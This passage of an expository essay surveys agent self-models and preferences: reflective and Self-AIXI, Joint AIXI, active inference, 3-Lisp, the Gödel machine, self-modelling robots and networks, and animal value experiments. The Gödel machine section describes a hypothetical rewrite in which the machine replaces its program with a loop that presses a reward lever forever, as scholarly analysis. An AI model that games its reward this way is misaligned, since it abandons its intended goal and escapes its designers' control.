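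Fallenstein and colleagues used a reflective oracle to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines that can consult the oracle. This reflective AIXI can compute its choices with the same oracle, so its hypotheses include environments that contain other agents like it. Its preference still consists of rewards and a planning rule. It can find out the probability of its own next action, but it plans by searching for the best action rather than by predicting what it will do. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

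*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem in general. It constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with any reasonable prior beliefs over the class. Jan Leike, a coauthor, published an earlier version with other colleagues in 2016, but according to the new paper, that version didn't state or prove the solution to the original problem quite correctly.

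Their results are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close the latest one is. These agents are therefore closer to real machines than AIXI, for which nobody has proved as good a result without allowing some error in its choices.

When these players know the game and play it repeatedly, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game also reach one if they explore by Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues assume that each player treats the others' strategies as independent of its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such a player defects even against an exact copy of itself.

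### Self-AIXI and Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a self-model to choose its actions. It has one set of weighted hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it plans only one step ahead and relies on the self-model to predict its later actions.

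Suppose a robot can enter a green room, where it gets a reward of 6, or a red room with two switches, one of which gives a reward of 10 and the other nothing. The robot knows all this and can press only one switch. AIXI would enter the red room, because its plan includes pressing the switch that gives 10. If Self-AIXI's self-model hasn't learned anything yet and predicts that it is equally likely to press either switch, Self-AIXI values the red room at 5 and enters the green one. It would enter the red room only if its self-model gave it more than a 60 per cent chance of pressing the switch that gives 10.

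Once inside the red room, Self-AIXI would always press the paying switch, because this takes only one step of planning. If its self-model learned to predict this, Self-AIXI would value the room at 10 and enter it. Planning one step ahead would then work as well as planning two. More learning could give Self-AIXI the benefit of planning even further ahead. Catt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually chooses as AIXI does.

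One assumption is that the self-model's behaviour isn't much further from optimal after an unusual action than after the actions the self-model expects. Some such condition is needed because, if the robot always enters the green room, it may never learn what it would do in the red one. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the condition fails for mixtures that weight hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does, and nobody has yet proved that it holds for a suitable class. Catt and colleagues also assumed, without proof, that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the hypotheses in its self-model. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class that meets this requirement, again using reflective oracles.

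Self-AIXI's preference consists of the same rewards as AIXI's, but its self-model is part of the mechanism that selects its actions. Two such robots with the same rewards and the same knowledge of the rooms could still enter different rooms because their self-models differ. Both rank 10 above 6 and differ only in what they expect themselves to do, although an observer might say that one of them prefers the green room. The self-model also learns from the actions it helps to produce, so it is causally connected to the mechanism in roughly Maes's sense, though it updates gradually and can be wrong in the meantime.

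Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment, so its actions are direct evidence only about its policy. Wyeth and Hutter's Joint AIXI has a single probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as though one program had produced both. It plans as AIXI does, using this distribution's probability for each percept given the history and its latest action. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which makes its planning a form of EDT. The distribution also assigns probabilities to its actions, but Joint AIXI doesn't use these to predict its later actions.

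Wyeth and Hutter prove that Joint AIXI's distribution can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the distribution gives to the actual rewards shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's own mixture can't fail this way, because it includes this environment with a fixed weight that no sequence of actions can reduce.

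A small correction called normalisation removes this failure. Some programs in the mixture stop or get stuck, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation scales them up so that they total 1. For example, if the symbol 1 has a probability of 0.6 and the symbol 0 has a probability of 0.1, dividing both by their sum, 0.7, gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this correction, the distribution eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

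The negative theorem also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, whereas Joint AIXI chooses its own. No program could produce the harmful sequences. In the copying environment, the best Joint AIXI can do is output 1 every time, which is easy to predict. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence, so they have found a weakness in its beliefs but haven't shown that it behaves badly.

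### Agents that predict whole universes

The embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also treat their actions as evidence about the world. Their hypotheses are universes, and each universe is a rule that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent gives each universe λ a weight w(λ) and averages them:

ρ(history) = Σ w(λ) λ(history).

This mixture has two parts. The self-model, ρ(a | h), gives the probability that the agent next takes action a after history h. The environment model, ρ(e | h, a), gives the probability that percept e follows if the agent then takes action a. The agent revises the weights after each of its own actions as well as after each percept.

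If every universe on the list is deterministic, the agent's action rules out all the universes in which it would have done something else. The agent therefore chooses as though its action decided which universe it lives in, and takes the action for which the remaining universes are the most rewarding.

In one version, the agent searches all possible policies for the one with the highest expected reward. It uses the environment model but replaces the self-model with each policy it considers. The self-model learns to predict the agent's choices, but the agent doesn't use those predictions in planning, so the self-model only reflects the mechanism that makes the choices. In another version, the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses the self-model to predict what it will do after that. Here, as in Self-AIXI, the self-model helps determine what the agent chooses.

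If either agent has a grain of truth, its self-model converges to its actual policy and its environment model to the true probabilities along the history that occurs. This condition is less straightforward than for AIXI because the true universe includes the agent. The agent's actions depend on its starting weights, so changing the weights can change which universe is the true one. The agent must also give every action positive probability. Otherwise it couldn't predict what would follow an action it was certain not to take, a problem that some of the agents that reason about their source code had. Including a universe in which everything happens at random prevents this.

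These agents can cooperate with copies of themselves. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other). They play many rounds, but each cares only about the current one. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other having the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool.

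Let c be the probability that a policy from the pool cooperates in this round. If the agent cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability α + (1 − α)c. If it defects, this probability falls to (1 − α)c. The two actions are therefore worth

cooperate: 2α + 2(1 − α)c

defect: 1 + 2(1 − α)c.

The terms containing c cancel, so cooperating is better exactly when α is above one half.

Agents that start with a lower α may cooperate later. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that also defected. If both agents have defected throughout, the probability of this was m if they have the same policy and m² if their policies are independent. The probability that they have the same policy is now

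α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose α is 0.3 and m is 0.6 after one round. The probability that the agents have the same policy is then about 0.42, so both defect again. If m falls to 0.4 after two rounds, the probability rises to about 0.52, and both cooperate from the third round on. But if many policies in the pool always defect, so that m never falls below about 0.43, the agents never cooperate.

The self-predicting agents cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, whereas two CDT agents would still defect. This cooperation depends heavily on α, and the paper's reason for making α large is that weighting universes by simplicity favours copies. A universe with two copies of an agent has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

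More generally, an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are coupled if learning about one can change what it believes about the other. The paper measures this coupling for a universe with policy π and environment ν by

S(λ) = log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))].

If the policy and the environment each have a total weight of 1/100, independent beliefs about them would give the combination a weight of 1/10,000. A weight of 1/200 would make the combination 50 times as likely as that. The coupling also lowers the known upper limit on the agent's total prediction error in that universe, though not necessarily the error itself. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs about itself and its environment.

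Two agents learning to cooperate is not enough evidence that they reason in this way. The paper also describes an agent that, like AIXI, has hypotheses only about its environment, including one that the environment copies the agent's action. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, it also learns to cooperate with its copy, because it believes that its cooperation causes the copy's. That belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it.

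An agent can also keep false beliefs about actions it never takes, as Demski and Garrabrant's agent that always went left could. The paper proves that, when agents are uncertain about their rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. An agent can therefore predict its own actions perfectly and still get much less reward than it could.

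The paper offers two ways to give these agents a grain of truth about a class that includes every computable universe, using either reflective oracles or a reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a mixture over machines that can consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. A reflective oracle has to assign probabilities to the output of machines that never finish, and those probabilities can be arbitrary. The inductor leaves such machines out of its predictions, but all agents that use it must have the same starting weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

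These self-models give probabilities for the agent's actions but do not state what the agent wants. Its preferences are in the rewards and the planning rule. Someone who could read only the self-model would have the same difficulty as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows an agent's whole policy but cannot tell which part of it comes from the agent's aims.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, encodes an agent's preferences in its predictions instead of in a separate reward. The agent prefers the observations it expects, and it acts to make those expectations come true. According to the theory, when someone reaches for a cup, her nervous system predicts the feeling of her hand on the cup. The prediction is false at first, but her nervous system moves her arm instead of revising the prediction. Velleman's account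 of intention similarly relies on a self-fulfilling prediction.

Models of decisions usually contain two distributions. Q is a forecast of what the agent will observe if it follows a given plan, and P gives a high probability to the observations it prefers. If the observations reveal the state of the world without ambiguity, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

Σ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / P(o)],

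which measures how far the forecast differs from the preferred distribution.

Suppose P gives coffee a probability of 0.73 and tea 0.27, which corresponds to utilities of 1 and 0 on an exponential scale. A button that always delivers coffee scores −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and one that always delivers tea scores about 1.31. The scores differ by 1, as the utilities do, and the agent chooses coffee because it prefers lower scores. But a button that delivers coffee 73 per cent of the time and tea otherwise scores 0, so the agent prefers it to certain coffee. An agent that maximised expected utility would press the coffee button. Supporters of active inference can describe this difference as curiosity, since the random button lets the agent learn something. The modeller can shrink the effect by raising P for coffee to 0.999, but a button that delivers tea once in a thousand presses would still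 beat certain coffee.

Critics object that this theory confuses wanting with predicting. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that accounts of the mind based only on prediction leave important parts of behaviour unexplained. Beliefs and desires normally respond differently to evidence. A person who learns that the kitchen has run out of coffee should stop expecting coffee, but she may well still want it. In an older form of the objection, critics ask why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and others reply that animals expect food and activity, so a dark room would surprise them. But an animal that had spent weeks in the dark would presumably still seek food and activity, so these expectations behave like desires.

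Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer answer the critics in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They point out that models of decisions contain some terms that correspond to beliefs and others that correspond to desires. When the agent learns that the coffee has run out, Q changes but P can stay the same. They distinguish these models from models of movement, which need not represent desires.

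This answers the charge of confusion for models with both distributions but weakens the claim that wanting is a kind of predicting. If P doesn't change when its predictions fail, it works as a preference even if the theory calls it an expectation. As with AIXI, the preference is then a separate part of the mechanism that selects actions. The random button shows that the two theories can still make different predictions about what an agent with a given preference will do.

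Active inference can also treat an agent's own actions as something the agent has to infer. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston and colleagues use "particle" for anything that has a boundary with its surroundings, from a stone to an animal. A particle can have internal states, sensory states that the outside world affects, and active states that affect the outside world. In what they call a strange particle, the active states affect the internal states only through the sensory states. They conclude that a strange particle looks as if it infers its own actions.

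A strange particle's internal states can also influence its active states, so its self-model can help drive its behaviour, as in Self-AIXI. However, Self-AIXI has a self-model by definition, while a strange particle has one only if its internal states are correctly interpreted as beliefs, which the words "looks as if" leave open. An observer could test this interpretation by altering the internal states that supposedly represent an action and checking whether the particle then behaves as though it had inferred a different one.

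## Programs and robots that represent themselves

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, explained a mind's model of itself with an example he took from Drew McDermott. Joan has a mental model of the room she is in. Because she is one of the things in the room, the model includes a smaller model of herself, which she calls "Myself". In *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky gives this smaller model two parts, Body and Mind. Joan can then say that she has a mind if asked, but she can't say where it is unless the model also links Mind to some part of Body, such as the head.

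Minsky describes a model of something as a simplified representation that helps answer some questions about it and may give wrong answers to most others. In his example, Joan has several models of herself for different purposes, including descriptions of her goals, abilities and social roles. These models need not agree. She can use them to guess whether she will carry out a plan. If she has a good model of how she makes a choice, she may call it a conscious decision. If she has no such model, she may say she used her free will, which Minsky translates as "I have no good theory of what made me do that."

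Minsky thinks Joan's descriptions of herself needn't be correct but are unlikely to last if they are never useful. He doesn't specify how these descriptions affect what she does. Engineers have had to specify this for their own systems, whose self-models are much narrower than Joan's.

### Programs that can change how they run

An ordinary program has no access to the process that carries it out. Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, to provide this access, and presented it in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), he argues that a system that reasons about itself needs an account of itself that is connected to what it describes. Without that connection, the account would be as useless as a drunk's speech on the evils of drink, if the drunk didn't realise that it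 applied to him.

A program's representation of itself has to reflect what the program is doing and also affect what it does next. Similarly, someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore needs a description of what she was doing when it capsized, and her conclusions have to change how she paddles afterwards. She also needs a place to think away from the rapids, just as a program needs a way to examine a computation without accidentally interfering with it.

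In 3-Lisp, a program called the processor runs other programs. It tracks the environment, which lists the current values of variables, and the continuation, which represents what remains to be done with the next result. A programmer can write a reflective procedure, which runs at the processor's level and receives the environment and continuation as data.

Smith's simplest example, THREE, passes the number 3 to whatever continuation it receives. In (+ 11 (three)), the continuation is effectively "add this to 11", so the answer is 14. Another procedure, BOUND, only checks whether a variable has a value in the environment. A third, QUIT, returns without using the continuation. This discards the steps the processor was about to follow, so the addition in (+ 11 (quit)) never happens.

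The processor is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another processor has to run it, and so on without end. Smith argues that a finite program can reproduce the behaviour of this infinite tower of processors, because only a limited number of levels hold information specific to the computation.

The self-representation in 3-Lisp can't become outdated. Maes explains in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) that such languages use a single representation both to run the program and to reason about it. By contrast, the table reader's ranking of drinks can be wrong because the machine stores it separately from the rows that determine its picks.

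This accuracy doesn't give a program knowledge of its own preferences. If an engineer wrote the calculator in 3-Lisp, a reflective procedure could look up the caffeine penalty and set it to zero, changing the machine's next pick before a meeting. But the penalty would be just another variable in the environment, with nothing to mark it as part of a preference.

Maes generalised Smith's idea to systems of any kind, including those made of logical statements or rules. A programmer could add a reflective rule that prints each rule the system is about to apply, without rewriting the other rules. Maes also discusses designs whose self-representation consists of statements about the system, such as a limit on a computation's running time. The interpreter, which runs the system, then has to find a way to make the statements true. In 1987 she considered it an open question how far anyone could build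 such a system. Such a statement resembles a preference more closely than an environment or a continuation does, because when the computation doesn't match the statement, the interpreter changes the computation rather than the statement.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite all of its software, including the part that decides when to rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes two initial components. A problem solver, which could be an ordinary learning algorithm, chooses the machine's outward actions. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the software, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the machine's expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a program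 can print its own text.

The machine rewrites itself only after proving that running a piece of code called switchprog at a stated time would yield higher utility than leaving its software unchanged. Suppose each step of computation reduces utility by 1 unit, and the searcher could make one of its own subroutines twice as fast. The rewrite would take 1,000 steps and save a million steps over the rest of the machine's life.

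1. The searcher writes code for the change into switchprog.
2. From the axioms about the hardware and its own software, it proves that the new subroutine would produce the same results in half the time.
3. Using the axioms for u, it proves that switching at time t is better than not switching. The difference is 999,000 units, but the machine only has to prove which option is better.
4. A checking routine confirms that the theorem has the right form and that there is enough time left before t.
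5. The routine changes one bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1. Once t has passed, it hands control to switchprog, which overwrites the old subroutine.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber therefore calls every such rewrite globally optimal, given the utility function u and a consistent set of axioms. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about the reliability of a successor's proofs.

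The theorem in step 3 compares two versions of the machine's state that differ only in the switchbit. Like replacing the agent in the five-and-ten problem with a constant, this avoids inferring what would happen from the fact that the machine won't switch. But the formula uses the same environment state in both versions. If the environment contained a copy of the machine, the machine would presumably treat the copy's choice as fixed, as a CDT agent does.

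The machine also can't read all of its own memory reliably, because some parts, such as the pointer to the next instruction, change while it reads them. It therefore accepts an observation as a theorem only after checking that reading that part of memory won't change it. When it can't read a value, it can sometimes work it out by analysing its own code.

The best candidate for the machine's preference is u, since u ranks outcomes and every rewrite depends on it. It is also part of the machine's description of itself, so the machine uses the same statement to describe its aim and to pursue it. However, the initial problem solver selects the machine's first actions, and its method may be far from optimal according to u. Someone who watched the machine before its first rewrite might therefore attribute a different preference to it.

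A rewrite could even remove u. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber points out that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. He also describes a world in which the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever forever. There, the machine might prove that it should replace its entire program with a loop that presses the lever, which would leave it with no utility function and no self-model. Its old preference would explain why it contains the loop, just as the engineer's copying of the calculator explains the table reader's rows, but no part of the machine would still represent that preference.

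### Robots that learn their own bodies

Software agents can now modify their own code, but a humanoid robot must also adapt its model of its body, according to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026). *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes an early robot that adapted its model of its body. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The researchers didn't tell it how its parts fitted together, but its software could represent any flat arrangement of eight limbs.

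The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then generated 15 candidate models of the body to explain the record. It simulated possible movements in all of them to find the one for which their predictions differed most. The robot performed that movement, and the software used the new data to improve the models. After 16 rounds, the software used the most accurate model to search in simulation for a way to move forward.

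Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two others that used random movements. They ran each method 30 times, with 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations per run. The robot was more likely to find the correct body plan when it chose its movements to settle disagreements between the models. The researchers then tried 30 gaits from the best model on the real robot. It clearly tended to move forward, which it didn't do with 30 random gaits, though it didn't travel exactly as far as the model predicted. When it lost the lower part of one leg, it resumed modelling, detected that the leg was shorter, and found a new gait. Robots that recovered by physical trial and error alone had needed hundreds or thousands of tests.

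This four-legged robot's software chose gaits by trying them on the self-model, so the model helped to select the robot's actions. The robot could also correct the model to match its body. If someone had lengthened a leg in the model, the robot would probably have walked differently, but its real leg would have stayed the same length. In Maes's example of a robot arm, by contrast, changing the stored position moves the arm itself.

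The researchers supplied the goal of moving forward separately from the self-model, as the standard for judging simulated gaits. They could have used the same model to make the robot turn around.

Later robots learned their self-models from cameras, but their goals remained separate from those models. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used a single first-person camera to train a model of a robot with 12 joints, without specifying the robot's body shape or the task it would perform. In the journal version (2025), the robot chooses each movement by generating several possible actions, predicting the state that would follow each one, calculating a reward for each predicted state and performing the action with the highest reward. Changing the reward formula would change what the robot does without altering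 its model of itself.

Columbia Engineering reports that another robot learned a self-model accurate to about 1 per cent of the space it could reach. When the researchers displayed this model, it looked like a flickering cloud that followed the robot's body. The robots in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, by Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), learn by watching their own movements, and can detect damage and recover from it. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes a system, published in 2025, that uses only camera images to learn how a robot responds to commands. It can control a robotic hand that contains no sensors.

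These systems assume that the robot already knows which body in the picture is its own. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body from among several by identifying the one that moves when it sends a command. It can then build a three-dimensional model of itself to help it reach for things and avoid obstacles.

Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images impaired robots' ability to model their shape, plan and recover from damage. Cleaning up the images restored performance to near its original level. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a robot that identifies damage to its limbs without a camera. The robot walks with its usual gait, records its motion and searches in simulation for the pattern of missing or faulty limbs that best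 reproduces the recording. It avoids random exploratory movements because they could cause further damage.

### Networks that predict their own states

A neural network can also learn to predict its own internal activity. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour images or film reviews. They gave some of the networks extra outputs that had to predict the activity of units in an earlier layer. Training minimised

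L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ(â − a)²,

where L_c is the classification error, a is the actual activity of a unit, â is the predicted activity, and n is the number of units predicted. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

Training can reduce the second term in two ways. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.09. Training could raise the prediction to 0.8, or it could lower the unit's activity to 0.5, which would make the self-model accurate by changing the network it represents.

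Premakumar and colleagues expected self-prediction to make the networks simpler. They measured simplicity by the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer, since connections close to zero have little effect, and by the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Both measures were lower in networks that predicted themselves, for all three tasks. For digits, the researchers tested hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 units, gave self-prediction five different weights from 1 to 50, and trained each version ten times. Greater weight generally led to simpler networks, but when the weight was 20 or 50, the networks with 64 and 128 units failed to learn the digits properly.

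Self-prediction didn't generally improve classification. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on the images and rose slightly on the film reviews. The researchers compared the self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task, so the results don't show whether predicting something else would have had the same effect.

In these networks, the self-model affects behaviour only through training. The network does not use the self-model's predictions to classify images, and the researchers removed the outputs that made those predictions before measuring complexity. The network was still simpler, although it no longer had an explicit self-model.

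A more recent system uses its self-model to choose what to do. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a network that disables or replaces its own components, observes the effects and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. As the number of experiments on pairs of components rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The network learned which components were essential and which could stand in for each other, but it didn't reliably detect components that had a greater effect together than separately.

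Tomaszewski then tested whether the self-model affected the system's choices. Two versions with the same self-model had to choose how to reorganise the network. One chose at random, while the other followed the model's predictions. Following the predictions reduced regret, a measure of how far a choice falls short of the best one, from 0.3826 to 0.2614. However, using the self-model was not significantly better than a simpler method that relied directly on remembered results. On a standard image task, the self-model also gave no advantage over testing repairs directly.

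Other researchers have given agents a model of their own attention. In a neural network, attention gives some inputs more weight than others. According to attention schema theory, the brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of it, the attention schema. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues tried several ways of adding such a model to agents that learn together. Agents performed best when the schema acted as an internal controller with a memory of its earlier states, though the researchers call these results preliminary. Premakumar and colleagues report that a schema has helped single agents only modestly but has greatly improved performance on tasks that require cooperation. They suggest that an agent that becomes simpler in order to predict itself may also be easier for others to predict.

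### Whether learning to predict produces a self-model

Premakumar and colleagues trained their networks to predict themselves. A more general claim is that any system will develop a self-model if it learns to predict its inputs and can act in ways that affect them. A robot that waves its arm in front of its camera will predict the next image badly if it ignores the arm, so learning should favour a model that includes the arm. The same should be true of attention, since shifting attention also changes the system's inputs.

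Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested part of this claim in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. They trained an agent to track and catch a ball in a noisy environment, which it saw through a movable window of attention. The agent also had spare computing resources that it could use freely. It used them to develop an attention schema, a model of its own attention, without being told to. These resources helped more when the agent was less certain where its window was. This supports the claim only for cases in which an agent's own state matters and is hard to keep track of.

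*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides most methods of recovering from damage into two groups. Some robots learn a model of their own dynamics, while others search directly for movements that work, without modelling their changed bodies. The direct methods often rely on the damaged robot behaving much like an earlier simulation, whereas self-modelling can cope with very large changes. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) tests direct feedback more strictly by giving robots with unfamiliar bodies and new faults only nine complete trials and no stored gaits.

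The claim is about systems that learn to predict, so robots that search directly for good movements aren't strict counterexamples. AIXI is a better test because it does learn to predict. If AIXI controlled a robot, it would have to learn how the robot's body responded to its commands, but it would still have no model of how it chooses them.

The argument from prediction is therefore strongest for models of the body. A model of the agent's own computation is useful when internal states affect what happens next and the agent can't read them directly, as with the ball-catching agent's attention window. A model of its goals would help an agent predict its own later choices, as when Joan wonders whether she will keep to a plan. The robot that Hu, Chen and Lipson trained chooses its next movement by scoring the predicted result, so it doesn't need a model of its goals to make that choice. None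 of these robots and networks learned a description of its own goals.

A self-model can affect an agent's choices without containing the agent's preferences. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (Bauermeister and Lanillos, 2022) describes a simulated active inference agent that can look at a mirror, a wall or a video of someone else's face. The agent has a belief about its own mood, and a separate table of preferences makes it prefer seeing itself happy or neutral to seeing itself sad.

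The researchers ran the agent for eight trials in each of two conditions. It began sad and believed that it was sad. In one condition, this belief had little influence on what the agent expected its face to look like, and it chose the mirror in trial 1. In the other, the belief had a strong influence, and the agent stayed with the video until trial 3. The agent's preferences were the same in both conditions, although an observer might conclude that it disliked mirrors more in the second.

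## Experiments on people and animals

Engineers who build a self-modelling robot know where they put its goal. Experimenters who study rats or people have no design to consult, so they change something, such as the value of a food or the activity of some neurons, and see whether choices change too. They can also ask people why they made their choices and compare the answers with the choices.

### Making a reward unattractive

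A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has become an automatic response to the lever. The rat's behavior looks the same in both cases while the food keeps coming. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used a test called outcome devaluation to distinguish between them.

1. The experimenter trains the rat to press the lever for a particular food.
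2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes that food unattractive. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, the usual method is to follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Another method is to let the animal eat its fill.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

Researchers call the pressing goal-directed if the rat now presses less, and a habit if it carries on. The last step must be done without food, because a rat that tasted the food again after pressing could learn that pressing now has a bad result, and then even a habit would fade. Without food, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

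Rats can take into account how much they currently want a food when choosing which lever to press. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, each rat had earned different foods from two levers, then ate its fill of one food before a five-minute test in which neither lever delivered anything. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. A general loss of energy or appetite would have reduced pressing on both levers.

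Whether animals work less for a reward that has lost its value depends on how much training they have had. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour they had worked for than after 45 minutes with another flavour. Adams found in 1982 that rats cut back if they had earned 100 pellets during training, but mostly kept pressing if they had earned 500.

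The reduced pressing is good evidence that a preference can be a cause, at least in Woodward's sense, because the experimenter changed how much the rat wanted the food without changing the lever, and the rat pressed less. In this respect the rat resembles the calculator. A table reader would press less only if its table already had a row for "this food made me ill", and the rat had no chance to learn such a row.

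Continued pressing is harder to interpret. It may be a habit, or the treatment may have failed to put the animal off the food, so experimenters have to check separately that the treatment worked. On some accounts, a habit is also compatible with a preference. In Guala's example, Tony still prefers to avoid pepperoni pizza when he avoids it without thinking.

The test also shows little about how the rat represents its goal. A rat that only marked each food as good or bad would pass as easily as one that gave each food a numerical value.

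### Neurons that track value

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such numbers in monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that takes one unit of grape juice half the time when the alternative is three units of apple juice. To that monkey, grape is worth three times as much as apple. In 2006, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, fired according to the value of the juice on offer or the juice the monkey chose. Their firing did not depend on which side of the screen the juice was on or which way the monkey had to move.

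Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory suggested that the neurons might have been responding to some feature of the juices, such as taste or quantity. It later published a notice, McDannald, Esber and colleagues' *Correction* (2014), which acknowledged Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's best evidence against this: across sessions with different pairs of juices, the neurons' relative sensitivity to the two juices varied with the monkey's relative preference between them. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) adds a kind of devaluation test. As monkeys consumed more of a reward, their choices showed that it was losing value to them, and the response of orbitofrontal neurons fell along with that value.

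Neurons can track an option's value without affecting choices. To test whether neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do affect choices, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric currents through the region in three monkeys (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, 2020).

In one experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other. A strong current during either offer made them favour the other one. When the current came during the second offer, their choices also became more erratic. The effects shrank with weaker currents and disappeared at the weakest. Ballesta and colleagues think the strong current interfered with the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen. It might also have interfered with something else, such as attention to the screen.

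Another experiment tested a more specific prediction, that a weak current would raise the juices' values. The neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so an electrode can't stimulate one group alone. Ballesta and colleagues got round this by using the fact that each group adjusts its firing to the range of values on offer in a session. For each juice,

change in value = (added firing ÷ full range of firing) × range of values.

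Suppose juice A varies in value from 0 to 4 during a session and juice B from 0 to 8, and both groups of neurons fire between 0 and 16 times a second. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to both groups should raise the value of A by 2/16 × 4 = 0.5 and the value of B by 2/16 × 8 = 1, so the monkey should choose B more often.

Two monkeys completed 97 sessions, with the current on in about half the trials. When it was on, their choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was 0.34 on the lower of two measures, so much of the variation between sessions had other causes. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer. Choices still generally shifted towards the juice with the wider range, so the choice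 of juices and the position of the electrode don't explain the shifts.

### Choosing without computing values

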